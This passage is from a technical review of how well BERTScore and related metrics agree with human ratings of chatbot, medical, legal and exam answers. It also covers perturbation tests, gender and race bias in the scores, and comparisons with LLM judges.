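| Online consultations, Chinese | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Wounds, Chinese | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

BERTScore does better here than in most of Yeh and colleagues' datasets. It matches or beats GPT-4o on four of the six sets but falls far behind on wounds. The wound result is surprising because Yim and colleagues consider wound care a narrower subject than dermatology or general health, with less variation between answers.

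GPT-4o's correlations may understate its ability because it could give only three different scores, which produces many ties. Yim and colleagues also compared systems' answers in pairs. GPT-4o matched the experts' verdict (better, worse or tied) 65 per cent of the time on consumer health, against 29 per cent for BERTScore. But that comparison is unfair to BERTScore, because it treated any two BERTScores less than 0.05 apart as a tie, which is a large margin for a metric with such a narrow range.

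Both methods relied heavily on reference answers. Without them, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.19 on the English skin questions and from 0.38 to 0.22 on wounds, no better than BERTScore on either.

Yim and colleagues also scored each doctor's answers about wounds against other doctors' answers. In English, the doctors' answers averaged a BERTScore of 0.663 and GPT-4o's averaged 0.664. In Chinese, the averages were 0.690 and 0.692. Human experts rated the doctors' answers clearly higher, giving them 0.975 out of 1 in both languages and GPT-4o's 0.863 in English and 0.661 in Chinese. GPT-4o's answers were compared with three references and the doctors' with only two, which may have raised GPT-4o's BERTScore slightly. Even so, BERTScore did not reflect a difference in quality that experts considered large.

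Agreement was higher in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which compared whole models on short medical answers. BERTScore's F1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.80 and a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the percentage of each model's answers that people marked correct, so it ranked the models in roughly the right order but misplaced some. An LLM judge reached 0.98 on both correlations.

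*MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, kept ROUGE and BERTScore only as secondary metrics because of their limited agreement with clinical judgement. It had 20 clinicians score responses to check its panel of LLM judges.

### Long legal answers

The highest correlations come from a study of German law. Nagl and colleagues selected 45 solutions to 15 exam-style cases for human grading. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing its origin. The table gives Pearson correlations with their average grade. Not every metric was available for every solution, so the last column also gives the number of solutions.

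| Metric | 15 model-written solutions | All available solutions |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.78 | 0.72 (45) |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 (45) |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 0.68 (45) |
| MoverScore | 0.85 | 0.85 (22) |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.59 (15) |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | −0.01 | 0.32 (22) |

Word counting does very well here. Nagl and colleagues point to the fixed form of German exam answers, which state a rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion. Good answers therefore share many phrases and citations with the reference. The reviewers also graded with a rubric based on the reference solution, so they partly rewarded resemblance to it. Longer solutions tended to do better on both measures. Adjusting for length weakened the correlations for word counting but did not remove them.

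The samples are too small to rank the metrics. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.11 to 0.85 for BERTScore (15 solutions) and from −0.12 to 0.65 for sentence embeddings (22 solutions).

A larger comparison used an LLM judge instead of human reviewers. On 180 model-written solutions to the same cases, the correlations with the judge's scores were 0.69 for ROUGE, 0.62 for MoverScore, 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.28 for sentence embeddings. The order is similar to the one found with human reviewers, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to the small sample. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' scores, so the judge is a reasonable but imperfect substitute.

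Length may have hurt BERTScore. The models' solutions averaged roughly 700 to 2,400 words, and an encoder with a 510-token limit would have processed only the beginning. But MoverScore normally uses an encoder with the same limit and did very well, so truncation explains at most part of BERTScore's weaker result.

BERTScore was much better at ranking whole models than at scoring individual solutions. On 581 published exam cases, its average scores put the 12 models in nearly the same order as the LLM judge did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Its Pearson correlation with the judge on individual solutions to those cases was only 0.37.

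### Retrieval and customer service

There is less evidence for chatbots that look up information before they answer. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, studied LAPDOG, a chatbot that retrieves short stories to give its character more of a history. For 20 conversations, two people and two language models rated responses from a person, LAPDOG and a simpler chatbot. The human and model ratings agreed closely with each other but not with BLEU, ROUGE or a third measure of shared words. The study didn't test BERTScore.

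Zhang and Traum also found that the original LAPDOG software had dropped some turns from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. A reference written for the full conversation may make no sense in the altered version, in which case even a perfect similarity measure would give high scores to the wrong responses.

In customer service, BERTScore is common but not trusted on its own. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) lists it among the standard automatic metrics and calls human assessment the gold standard. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) uses it only to supplement an LLM judge, arguing that a support conversation has no single correct summary and that similarity doesn't capture factual accuracy. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they are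 based on the nature of the task rather than on measurements of agreement.

### Why the results differ

The spread of quality among the responses probably explains part of the variation. Suppose a metric's score equals a response's true quality plus random error. If quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$ and the error one of $\sigma_e$, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

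When the spread of quality and the metric's error are both 1, the correlation is 0.71. If chatbots improve and the spread of quality halves while the error stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the metric is no worse. This could be why BERTScore's best result in Yim and colleagues' study was on the systems from 2017. The legal solutions also varied widely. The LLM judge's average scores for the 12 models ranged from 38 to 69 out of 100.

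Fluent models can also differ in ways that barely affect BERTScore. *MedMeta* (2026) had language models write the conclusions of medical reviews, either from the correct studies or from negated versions that led to false conclusions. Over six model set-ups, the average BERTScore was about 0.84 in both cases. If quality depends mainly on whether a conclusion is true, a metric that scores true and false conclusions the same can't agree with expert ratings, however widely quality varies.

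Agreement should also be higher when raters have the reference in mind, as the law reviewers did. Yim and colleagues asked their Chinese rater to judge consistency with the references, and BERTScore agreed with the rater fairly well on two of the three Chinese sets. But agreement was only 0.12 on wounds, so having raters consider the reference isn't enough by itself.

BERTScore agrees most closely with human ratings when the rater creates the reference by editing the response. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), people rated how well AI-written summaries suited an audience and edited the summaries. BERTScore between the original and edited versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with the ratings. That figure includes participants excluded from the main analysis, where the correlation was considerably lower. BERTScore also had a correlation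 of −0.95 with the number of characters changed, so counting the changed characters would have worked about as well.

Finally, the reliability of human ratings varies. In the study of customer support summaries, experts audited a sample to establish which statements were truthful. Measured against those audits, ordinary annotators had an F1 of 0.385 and GPT-4o had 0.525. A metric's agreement with such annotators, whether high or low, may therefore reflect their errors rather than how well the metric judges the facts.

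## Testing what the scores miss

A perturbation test is a way to find mistakes that a metric overlooks, which a correlation with human ratings doesn't reveal. The tester changes one thing in a good response, scores the response again and measures how far the score falls.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a customer asks a support chatbot what will happen about a refund, and the reference is "Anna will call Mark at 3 on Friday about the refund." Each of these changes tests something different:

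| Change | Changed response |
|---|---|
| Negation | Anna will not call Mark at 3 on Friday about the refund. |
| Number | Anna will call Mark at 5 on Friday about the refund. |
| Name | Anna will call Peter at 3 on Friday about the refund. |
| Swapped roles | Mark will call Anna at 3 on Friday about the refund. |
| Word order | Anna Mark will call Friday on 3 at about the refund. |
| Fluent but false statement | Anna called Mark at 3 on Friday and paid the refund. |
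| Harmless rewording | Anna will phone Mark at three on Friday about the refund. |

The harmless rewording is a control. A copy of the reference has a raw score of 1 and almost any edit lowers it, so a drop alone doesn't show that the edit introduced an error. If changing "3" to "5" lowers the score by 0.01 and changing "call" to "phone" lowers it by 0.02, the metric gives the wrong time a higher score than a correct paraphrase.

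A single example can mislead, so it is better to apply each change to about a hundred responses and count how often the false version scores below the harmless one. Some of the starting responses should differ from their references, because chatbots rarely reproduce a reference word for word.

### One token in twenty

BERTScore averages over tokens, so one wrong token in a long response has little effect. Suppose the reference and the candidate have $n$ tokens each and are identical except for one. If the two differing tokens have a cosine of $c$ and are each other's best match, and every other token matches perfectly, then precision, recall and F1 are all

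$$\frac{(n-1) + c}{n} = 1 - \frac{1-c}{n}$$

If the response has 20 tokens and the cosine between "3" and "5" is 0.8, the score is (19 + 0.8) / 20 = 0.99. The same error gives 0.96 in a five-token response and 0.998 in a hundred-token response.

The encoder also changes the vectors of the surrounding tokens, which lowers the score further. If the other 19 best matches dropped to 0.99 each, the score would be about 0.98. But a correct paraphrase changes many tokens. If its best matches average 0.93, it scores 0.93, well below the false copy. For the wrong number alone to lower the copy's score to 0.93, its cosine would have to be −0.4, which is very unlikely because even unrelated tokens usually have high cosines.

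A negation can have even less effect. Adding "not" to an exact copy of a 20-token reference gives the candidate one extra token, which lowers precision. Recall barely changes, since the other tokens' vectors shift only slightly. If the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.7 and we ignore those shifts, precision is 20.7 / 21 = 0.986 and F1 is 0.993.

IDF weighting makes some errors easier to detect and others harder. If the wrong number has a weight of 6 and the other tokens have weights of 2, the score falls to 0.973 instead of 0.99. But "not" is a common word, so it might get a weight of 0.5, and it would then lower precision by 0.004 instead of 0.014.

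### Swapped words

Swapping two words is a harder test, because every word in one text still has an identical word in the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They checked whether the metric gave true paraphrases higher scores than false ones. For comparison, they used ordinary pairs of questions from Quora, where the false pairs are related but different questions.

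They measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | Ordinary pairs | Word-swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| CharacTER, which counts edits to characters | 0.698 | 0.650 |
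| BERT trained on ordinary pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT trained on both kinds | not given | 0.831 |

When words are swapped, BLEU does little better than guessing, while BERTScore keeps most of its performance. BERTScore's vectors therefore carry some information about who did what to whom. However, its advantage over CharacTER is much smaller than its advantage over BLEU, and the word-swapped set had only 667 examples.

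An AUC of 0.685 is still far from reliable. If you pick one true and one false paraphrase at random, the false one scores higher nearly a third of the time. If the scores of both groups followed normal curves with the same spread, and half the pairs were true paraphrases, the best cut-off would classify about 63 per cent of pairs correctly.

The trained models did worse than guessing until their training included sentence pairs with swapped words, presumably because they had learned to treat shared words as a sign of the same meaning. After training on such pairs, BERT scored 0.831. A trained model can therefore detect the difference in meaning, but BERTScore's averages capture only part of it.

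### Close copies and correct rewordings

*A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) compared incorrect translations with correct ones that use different words. The first test used German sentences chosen for particular difficulties, each with two correct English translations and one or two incorrect ones. One correct translation served as the reference, and the metric passed if the other correct translation scored higher than every incorrect one.

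BERTScore passed 75.5 per cent of the time and BLEU 36.2 per cent. Because 71 per cent of the examples had two incorrect translations, random scores would pass about 38 per cent of the time, so BLEU did no better than guessing. BERTScore passed every example involving ambiguous words, where a mistake usually produces an obviously wrong word. It passed only 42.9 per cent of those involving function words, such as the tag in "You're crazy, aren't you?", where "You're crazy, right?" is correct and "You're crazy, or?" is not. Some categories had very few examples, so their percentages are rough.

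The second experiment is more revealing. It used faulty machine translations, each with a corrected version and an independent translation by a person. Hanna and Bojar ran the test twice, using each correct text once as the reference and once as the competitor to the faulty translation. These are the percentages of cases in which BERTScore scored the correct text higher:

| Error in the machine translation | Independent translation as reference | Corrected version as reference |
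|---|---|---|
| Word order | 97.0 | 44.4 |
| Wrong word | 98.2 | 46.2 |
| Missing word | 97.0 | 46.3 |
| Untranslated word | 100.0 | 72.7 |

Both columns use the same faulty translations. When the reference is a corrected version of the faulty text, the two share most of their wording, which outweighs the error about half the time. BLEU did much worse, with under 50 per cent in every category of the first column and under 13 per cent in the second.

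BERTScore may even be measuring resemblance correctly here, because a sentence with one wrong word can be closer to the reference than a free translation is. But the result is wrong for anyone who wants to know which text is correct. A chatbot that learns the standard phrasing of a company's answers but gets the details wrong could likewise score higher than one that gives correct answers in different words.

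Hanna and Bojar also tested BERTScore on essays by English learners, which several annotators had corrected separately. Sentences with errors scored lower on average than their corrected versions. The average for flawed sentences fell from 0.841 with one error to 0.812 with five, which Hanna and Bojar take as evidence that BERTScore ranks degrees of error correctly. But the groups contain different sentences, and the average for the fully corrected versions also fell, from 0.850 to 0.821. The gap between flawed and corrected sentences was 0.009 in both groups, so this is weak evidence that BERTScore lowers the score further as errors increase.

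Differences in style lowered scores much more than errors did. Essay sentences with five errors averaged 0.812 when compared with a corrected version of the same essay, while two correct but independent translations averaged only 0.587 when compared with each other. Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore may suit comparisons between very different systems better than comparisons between similar ones. It may therefore be less useful to a developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot.

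### Whether a score falls and how far

Two larger studies seem to disagree about negation because they measure different things. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, asked whether scores fall far enough. They made 34 kinds of change to texts from six tasks, including conversations from DailyDialog++, and 15 annotators judged how much each kind of change damaged the text. Let $h$ be the human score and $f$ the metric's score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, for an original text $p$ and a changed text $\hat{p}$. The deviation is

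$$s = \big(h(\hat{p}) - h(p)\big) - \big(f(\hat{p}) - f(p)\big)$$

If people would lower a score by 0.80 for a negation and the metric lowers it by 0.02, the metric's deviation from human judgment is −0.80 + 0.02 = −0.78. On translations, BERTScore and MoverScore deviated substantially from human judgment for negations, antonyms, and changed names and numbers.

On dialogue, none of the metrics lowered their scores appropriately when a generic reply such as "ok" or "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" replaced a good response. This weakness is more serious for chatbots than missing a spelling error, because chatbots often give dull replies.

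The size of these deviations depends partly on each metric's scale. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that a metric with a very narrow range will generally show small changes. A fall of 0.02 looks small next to a human penalty of 0.80, but it could be large for a metric whose scores for good and random responses differ by only 0.05. Dividing each fall by the gap between real and shuffled pairs would make the comparison fairer. Comparing with the harmless rewording avoids the problem, because its score is on the same scale.

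In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested only whether the score falls as errors increase. They scored one human text against another, then added more and more of a single kind of error. BERTScore passed most of these tests, including the one for negation, but a metric can pass that test and still penalize negation much too little.

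BERTScore's clearest failure was on truncated news summaries. Removing the end of a summary lowered recall, as it should, but raised precision enough that F1 didn't fall. He et al. suspect that different summaries of the same article agree more at the beginning than at the end. The same could happen with chatbot responses that open with a standard greeting and put the useful information last.

They recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. A standard way to do the second is

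$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where a $\beta$ above 1 favours recall. Suppose cutting a response short changes precision from 0.60 to 0.70 and recall from 0.60 to 0.53. F1 rises slightly, from 0.600 to 0.603, but with a $\beta$ of 2 the score falls from 0.600 to 0.557.

Unnecessary text can raise recall. When He and colleagues submitted a whole news article as its own summary, recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, while precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177 and F1 from 0.223 to 0.065. A chatbot that pastes in an entire help page instead of answering the question could raise its recall in the same way.

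Passing such tests doesn't make a metric good. BLEU passed all the translation tests that He and colleagues ran, but BERTScore agrees better with human ratings of translations.

### Wrong answers in Greek examinations

The same weaknesses appear when recent models make real mistakes. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) gave four language models questions from Greek entrance examinations for selective schools and universities. They scored the open-ended answers with BERTScore and with an LLM judge, Gemma-3-27B, which had marking instructions for each subject. One completely wrong mathematics answer had a BERTScore of 0.70, while the judge gave it 0.

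The table gives each model's average on both sets of examinations, out of 100:

| Model | Schools, BERTScore | Schools, judge | Universities, BERTScore | Universities, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KriKri-8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Average BERTScores stay between 64 and 71, while the judge's average scores range from 31 to 84. On university mathematics, Qwen leads Llama by 4 points on BERTScore and by 74 points on the judge's scores.

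Kyriazi and colleagues say that BERTScore over-reports Llama's performance, but the metric's narrow range could make Llama's scores look too high even if it ranked the models perfectly. On the school examinations, BERTScore ranks the models in nearly the same order as the judge, with only KriKri and Llama close together.

The models' ranking on the university examinations is stronger evidence, because rescaling the scores could not correct it. Qwen ranks last on BERTScore but first with the judge, while Llama ranks second on BERTScore but last with the judge. Part of the difference comes from Latin, where Qwen had the lowest BERTScore of the four models and the highest mark from the judge.

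The judge is an imperfect standard. Kyriazi and colleagues found that it sometimes gave wrong answers a quarter of the marks for effort, and it comes from the same developer as one of the models. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 74-point gap in mathematics. The gap is also consistent with how the scores are calculated, since a wrong solution can use nearly the same terms, symbols and steps as the right one.

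### Social bias in the scores

Swapping a pronoun or a name can also reveal bias that a metric inherits from its encoder. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) used sentences such as "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help" as references. The two candidates had "she" or "he" in place of the second "the nurse". The reference doesn't give the nurse's gender, so both should get the same score, but "she" scored 72.5 and "he" 53.4. When the reference was about a chief who was satisfied with a housekeeper, "he" scored 63.4 for the chief and "she" 43.0.

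A picture of the word matches in MoverScore shows one way gender bias can affect a score. MoverScore matched "she" with "nurse", but matched "he" only with "the". The encoder had learned to associate women with nursing, and the matching step turned that association into a higher score.

Over 396 such pairs, the average gap was 6.99 for BERTScore with its default English encoder, 1.08 for METEOR and 0.10 for BLEU. The study rescaled each metric's scores so that the lowest in the dataset became 0 and the highest 100, which makes these gaps look larger than they would on BERTScore's usual scale. If the raw scores ran only from 0.95 to 1, a gap of 7 would be a raw difference of 0.0035.

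The averages also count gaps for and against the stereotype alike. When opposite gaps are allowed to cancel, BERTScore's average falls to 4.43, and MoverScore's falls from 13.24 to 1.67. BERTScore's gaps therefore mostly run in one direction, while MoverScore's are split almost evenly.

BERTScore also had larger gaps than BLEU for race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The largest was 8.23, for age, where BLEU's gap was 2.35. For race, though, BERTScore's gap of 2.59 was slightly smaller than METEOR's 2.79.

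Gao and Wan found a smaller gender effect in ordinary image captions. The male and female versions had the same average BERTScore, 0.898, but the male version scored higher in 59 per cent of 340 pairs. Greedy Matching showed a stronger preference on the same captions.

They also tested whether BERTScore associates European American names more strongly than African American names with pleasant words. In three tests on single words, the effect was about 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations. In simple sentences it was only 0.1 to 0.2, perhaps because the other words diluted it. Bias may therefore matter most in very short responses, such as a reply that is only a name.

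Even a small bias in the scores can affect a comparison between chatbots if one guesses stereotyped pronouns more often, because averaging over more responses won't remove the bias.

One remedy is to replace the encoder. *BERTScore is Unfair* tried versions of BERT-large that other researchers had trained to rely less on gender. One had extra training with more of the network switched off at random, which reduced the gender gap from 4.39 to 2.98. Another was trained on text with gendered words swapped, which reduced it to 2.09. The correlation with human ratings of translations hardly changed, from 0.796 for the original to 0.797 and 0.794.

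The study also added adapters, small trainable layers, to an existing encoder and left the rest of it unchanged. Let $M$ be the original metric and $M_A$ the metric with adapters. Training reduces

$$\big(M_A(c_1, r) - M_A(c_2, r)\big)^2 + \big(M_A(p, h) - M(p, h)\big)^2$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are male and female versions of a sentence, $r$ is a neutral version, and $p$ and $h$ are an ordinary pair of sentences. The first term pushes the two versions towards the same score, and the second keeps other scores close to their original values. With BERT-base, the gender gap fell from 8.73 to 4.21, while the translation correlation fell only from 0.796 to 0.794.

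Both remedies leave about half of the gap or more. The study tested them only for gender, and it checked the metric's accuracy on translations and summaries but not on dialogue. When a reference doesn't specify gender, a developer can remove the gap without any training by scoring the male and female versions of a response and averaging the two scores. A chatbot then gains nothing by guessing the stereotyped gender. This method doubles the number of scores to compute and requires care with names and pronouns.

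## Deciding when to use embedding scores

BERTScore is cheap but ignores the conversation. The alternatives use the conversation and cost more:

| Method | Uses the conversation | Uses a reference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding scores | No | Yes | Writing the references |
| Metrics trained on conversations | Yes | Some do | Training on conversations like the chatbot's |
| LLM judge | Yes | Optional | A fee or computing time for every response |
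| Human raters | Yes | Usually not | Pay and waiting time for every new set of responses |

All the automatic methods need a sample of human ratings to check them against. BERTScore costs far less to run than LLM judges and can score a thousand responses in seconds. *MedHELM* estimates that its panel of three LLM judges costs up to about $770 to $960 for each model tested, over 13 sets of open-ended medical tasks.

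### Metrics trained on conversations

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) combines a score for similarity to the reference with a trained score for how well the response fits the user's last message.

The similarity score resembles Vector Extrema, but it keeps both the largest and the smallest entry in each position. In the earlier example, the reference vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 1, 0, 0), and the candidate vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) become (0.8, 0.6, 0.6, −0.8). The cosine between the two combined vectors is 0.70, compared with 0 for Vector Extrema.

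For the trained score, a neural network takes the message and the response and produces a number between 0 and 1. Training needs no human ratings. Each example has a message $q$, its real reply $r$ and a random reply $r^-$ from another conversation, and the training reduces

$$\max\{0,\; \Delta - s(q, r) + s(q, r^-)\}$$

Here $s$ is the network's score and $\Delta$ is the margin by which the real reply should outscore a random one. With a margin of 0.5, a real reply at 0.7 and a random one at 0.4 give a loss of 0.2, so training continues to widen the gap.

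RUBER rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and takes their average, minimum or maximum. On a neural chatbot's replies in Chinese, the minimum agreed with human ratings slightly better than either score alone.

*Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) introduces BERT-RUBER, which replaces RUBER's static vectors with BERT's, uses a simpler network and trains it to classify replies as real or random. On 300 English replies, the new vectors alone raised the Pearson correlation between the trained part's scores and human ratings from 0.28 to 0.38, and all three changes together raised it to 0.55.

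Adding the similarity score made BERT-RUBER worse. The correlation fell to 0.49 with the maximum of the two scores and to 0.05 with the minimum. The one-to-many problem could explain this, because the minimum rule gives a low score to a response that fits the conversation but matches the reference poorly. But the same rule worked well for Tao and colleagues, and Ghazarian and colleagues suspect that a difference in data or language explains the conflicting results. Anyone who combines the two kinds of score should therefore check that the reference-based score helps.

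Reference-free metrics score a response without comparing it to a reference response. Mehri and colleagues describe USR, which combines separate models for fluency, relevance and the use of supplied facts. Another metric, FED, estimates how likely certain hand-written follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the chatbot is confusing, would be after the response. Mehri and colleagues warn that these metrics measure few qualities and often do worse on new kinds of conversation.

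### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt containing the conversation, the criteria and one or more responses to judge.

Without a reference, the judge has to rely on the conversation and on what it learned in training, which won't include a particular shop's opening hours. A reference can supply such facts, but it can also mislead the judge on open-ended tasks, as it did with story endings in *RevisEval*.

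*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) lists three known biases of LLM judges. Position bias favours a response because of where it appears in the prompt, verbosity bias favours long responses, and self-preference favours text from the judge's own model. *CliCARE* (2025), which presents a system that summarizes cancer records and recommends treatment, tested its own judge for all three and found them. It then took steps to reduce them and compared the judge's ratings with those of three oncologists.

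The developer can easily test for position bias by asking for each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and counting how often the verdict changes. According to *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026), judges agree more with people when the prompt asks for an explanation as well as a number.

### The case for embedding scores

BERTScore will give the same result next year if the software, encoder and settings stay the same, but a company that provides a judge model online can change or withdraw it.

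Judges that run on a developer's own computer can be nearly as repeatable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 responses three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97 per cent of responses, and Qwen did for 92 per cent. But the judges' Pearson correlations with the average of nine human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34, and Llama's scores averaged 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The judges were small and the responses came from a very weak chatbot, so stronger judges may do much better.

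BERTScore also has no prompt to tune. Developers still have to choose an encoder, a layer and a set of references, and these choices can change which chatbot scores highest. But they can fix these choices once and report them in a single line.

Position bias can't affect BERTScore, because the program scores each response separately. Self-preference can't arise directly either, but if a language model wrote the references, chatbots that write like that model may score higher.

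*Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) partly addresses self-preference. When DeepSeek judged answers to statistics questions, its scores correlated with people's scores most strongly when the answers were its own, so its scores separated its good answers from its bad ones. It could still have overrated all of them, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation.

### The case against

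BERTScore's main weaknesses are that it doesn't account for the conversation and that some factual errors barely change the score. An LLM judge can consider both the conversation and these errors, so it should agree better with people. In the statistics study, every LLM judge agreed with people much better than BERTScore or BLEU did.

*MedHELM* found much less of a gap. It compared both methods with clinicians' ratings of 31 notes from medical visits and 25 answers to health questions. The table gives intraclass correlations, which measure agreement between raters and equal 1 when it is perfect:

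| Responses | BERTScore | ROUGE | Panel of LLM judges | Between clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.305 | 0.458 |
| Health questions | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.625 | 0.520 |
| Both | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.474 | 0.426 |

*MedHELM* concludes that the panel agrees with clinicians more closely than the standard metrics do, but the figures hardly support that for BERTScore. On the combined data, the 95 per cent intervals are 0.05 to 0.67 for BERTScore and 0.10 to 0.69 for the panel. BERTScore also did slightly better than the panel on health questions, the task closest to a chatbot's.

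*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* is the most relevant study for conversation because it measured resemblance and quality separately. Professional writers produced hundreds of dialogues, and language models including GPT-5 wrote alternative versions of the turns. Five people rated how closely each version matched the writer's turn in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable reply. In one example, a user asks how to check whether a printer is the default. One annotator judged that the model's reply only partly matched the writer's in content and differed in style, but still called it reasonable.

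The study found that the older metrics and single reference-free judges were both unreliable. Combining several judges improved the correlation with human ratings by about 30 per cent. The annotators could see the writer's turn when they rated reasonableness, so they may have favoured replies that resembled it.

How well judges agree with people depends heavily on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found correlations with experts from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. In *MultiTalk* (2026), a test of speech models in group conversations, one judge's Spearman correlations with human ratings were at least 0.84, and another's were 0.73 to 0.77. The 100 samples came from five models, so some of that agreement may be due to large differences between the models.

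Other judges did badly on qualities that matter in chat. In *StoryMI* (2026), which tested judges on generated therapy conversations, their scores had correlations with human ratings of 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but close to zero for coherence, naturalness and empathy. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, the correlation was only about 0.13. The judges there gave nearly every response a high score, so their scores fell in a narrow range, as BERTScore's do.

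Similarity scores are less informative if developers also use them in training. Zhang and Traum point out that LAPDOG was trained to score well on measures of shared words and then evaluated with the same measures. A gain on those measures may mean only that the training worked as intended. The same would apply to a chatbot trained on BERTScore.

### Agreement with a judge

Researchers often have thousands of judge scores and few human ratings, so they may test BERTScore against the judge. In *What Comes Next?*, Hyeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Omni-StoryBench, a benchmark in which systems continue children's picture books with an image, narration and speech. The reference narration is the text on the book's real next page. Across 32 system configurations, average BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 and a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the average score from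 three LLM judges.

Only 13 underlying models produced the narration for the 32 configurations, many of which differ only in their image or speech software, so the configurations are not independent tests. With 13 independent points, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.54 would run from about −0.02 to 0.84.

Length explains some of the disagreement between BERTScore and the judge scores. The reference narrations averaged 107 characters, while those from the largest models averaged over 200. Longer narrations tended to have lower BERTScores and slightly higher judge scores. Hyeon and colleagues think the extra detail is poorly suited to a children's book. If so, the lower BERTScores were partly justified.

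Human raters also scored a sample of the narrations, and their averages had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the judges'. It might seem to follow that BERTScore agrees moderately well with people. But if a metric has a correlation of $a$ with a judge, and the judge has a correlation of $b$ with people, the metric's correlation with people can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}$$

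With $a = 0.54$ and $b = 0.92$, the range is about 0.16 to 0.83, which is too wide to settle the answer even with a very good judge. The range is wider still with a weaker judge.

A judge's errors can also correlate with the metric being tested. In the German law study, Nagl and colleagues subtracted the human grades from the judge's scores and found that the differences had a correlation of −0.54 with BLEU. The judge therefore gave less credit than people did to solutions that shared many phrases with the reference, so testing BLEU against that judge would make BLEU look worse than it is. Part of this correlation could come from the judge using a narrower range of marks than people did.

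Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Hyeon and colleagues' three judges ranked the narrations almost identically, but the researchers caution that this doesn't rule out shared biases. In the healthcare chatbot study, two judges correlated at about 0.40 with each other, three times their correlation with people.

### A support bot with approved answers

When a shop has one approved answer to each common question, that answer determines what a good response must say, so similarity to it is a reasonable first test of quality.

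Suitable metrics are BERTScore recall and F1, along with an exact check that the numbers, dates and names in the response match those in the approved answer. An LLM judge with access to the approved answer can then review the responses that BERTScore or the exact check flags.

The references are the approved answer and two or three rewordings that staff have approved. Each response receives its highest score against any of them. If the right response is sometimes to ask a question or pass the customer to a person, those responses need references too. Staff must update the references whenever a policy changes, or correct new answers will score badly.

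**Validation sample.** *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, is a useful example. Three annotators scored 200 conversations, and the researchers compared the scores of five candidate judges with theirs, using Spearman correlation and average error. Average error would reveal a judge that scores everything too high. For the shop, three people who know its policies could mark 200 real responses right or wrong. The developer should also prepare about 100 answers with one wrong fact each and 100 rewordings that keep the meaning.

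BERTScore can't be used alone to approve answers if the false versions often score higher than the rewordings, as earlier tests suggest they will. It may still help staff choose which responses to review. Suppose 40 of the 200 responses are wrong, and a cut-off flags 36 of them along with 100 of the 160 correct ones. Staff would have to review 136 responses and would still miss four errors. Even a cut-off that caught all 40 could still miss about 7 per cent of errors in the long run. Most shops would do better to send every response to the judge.

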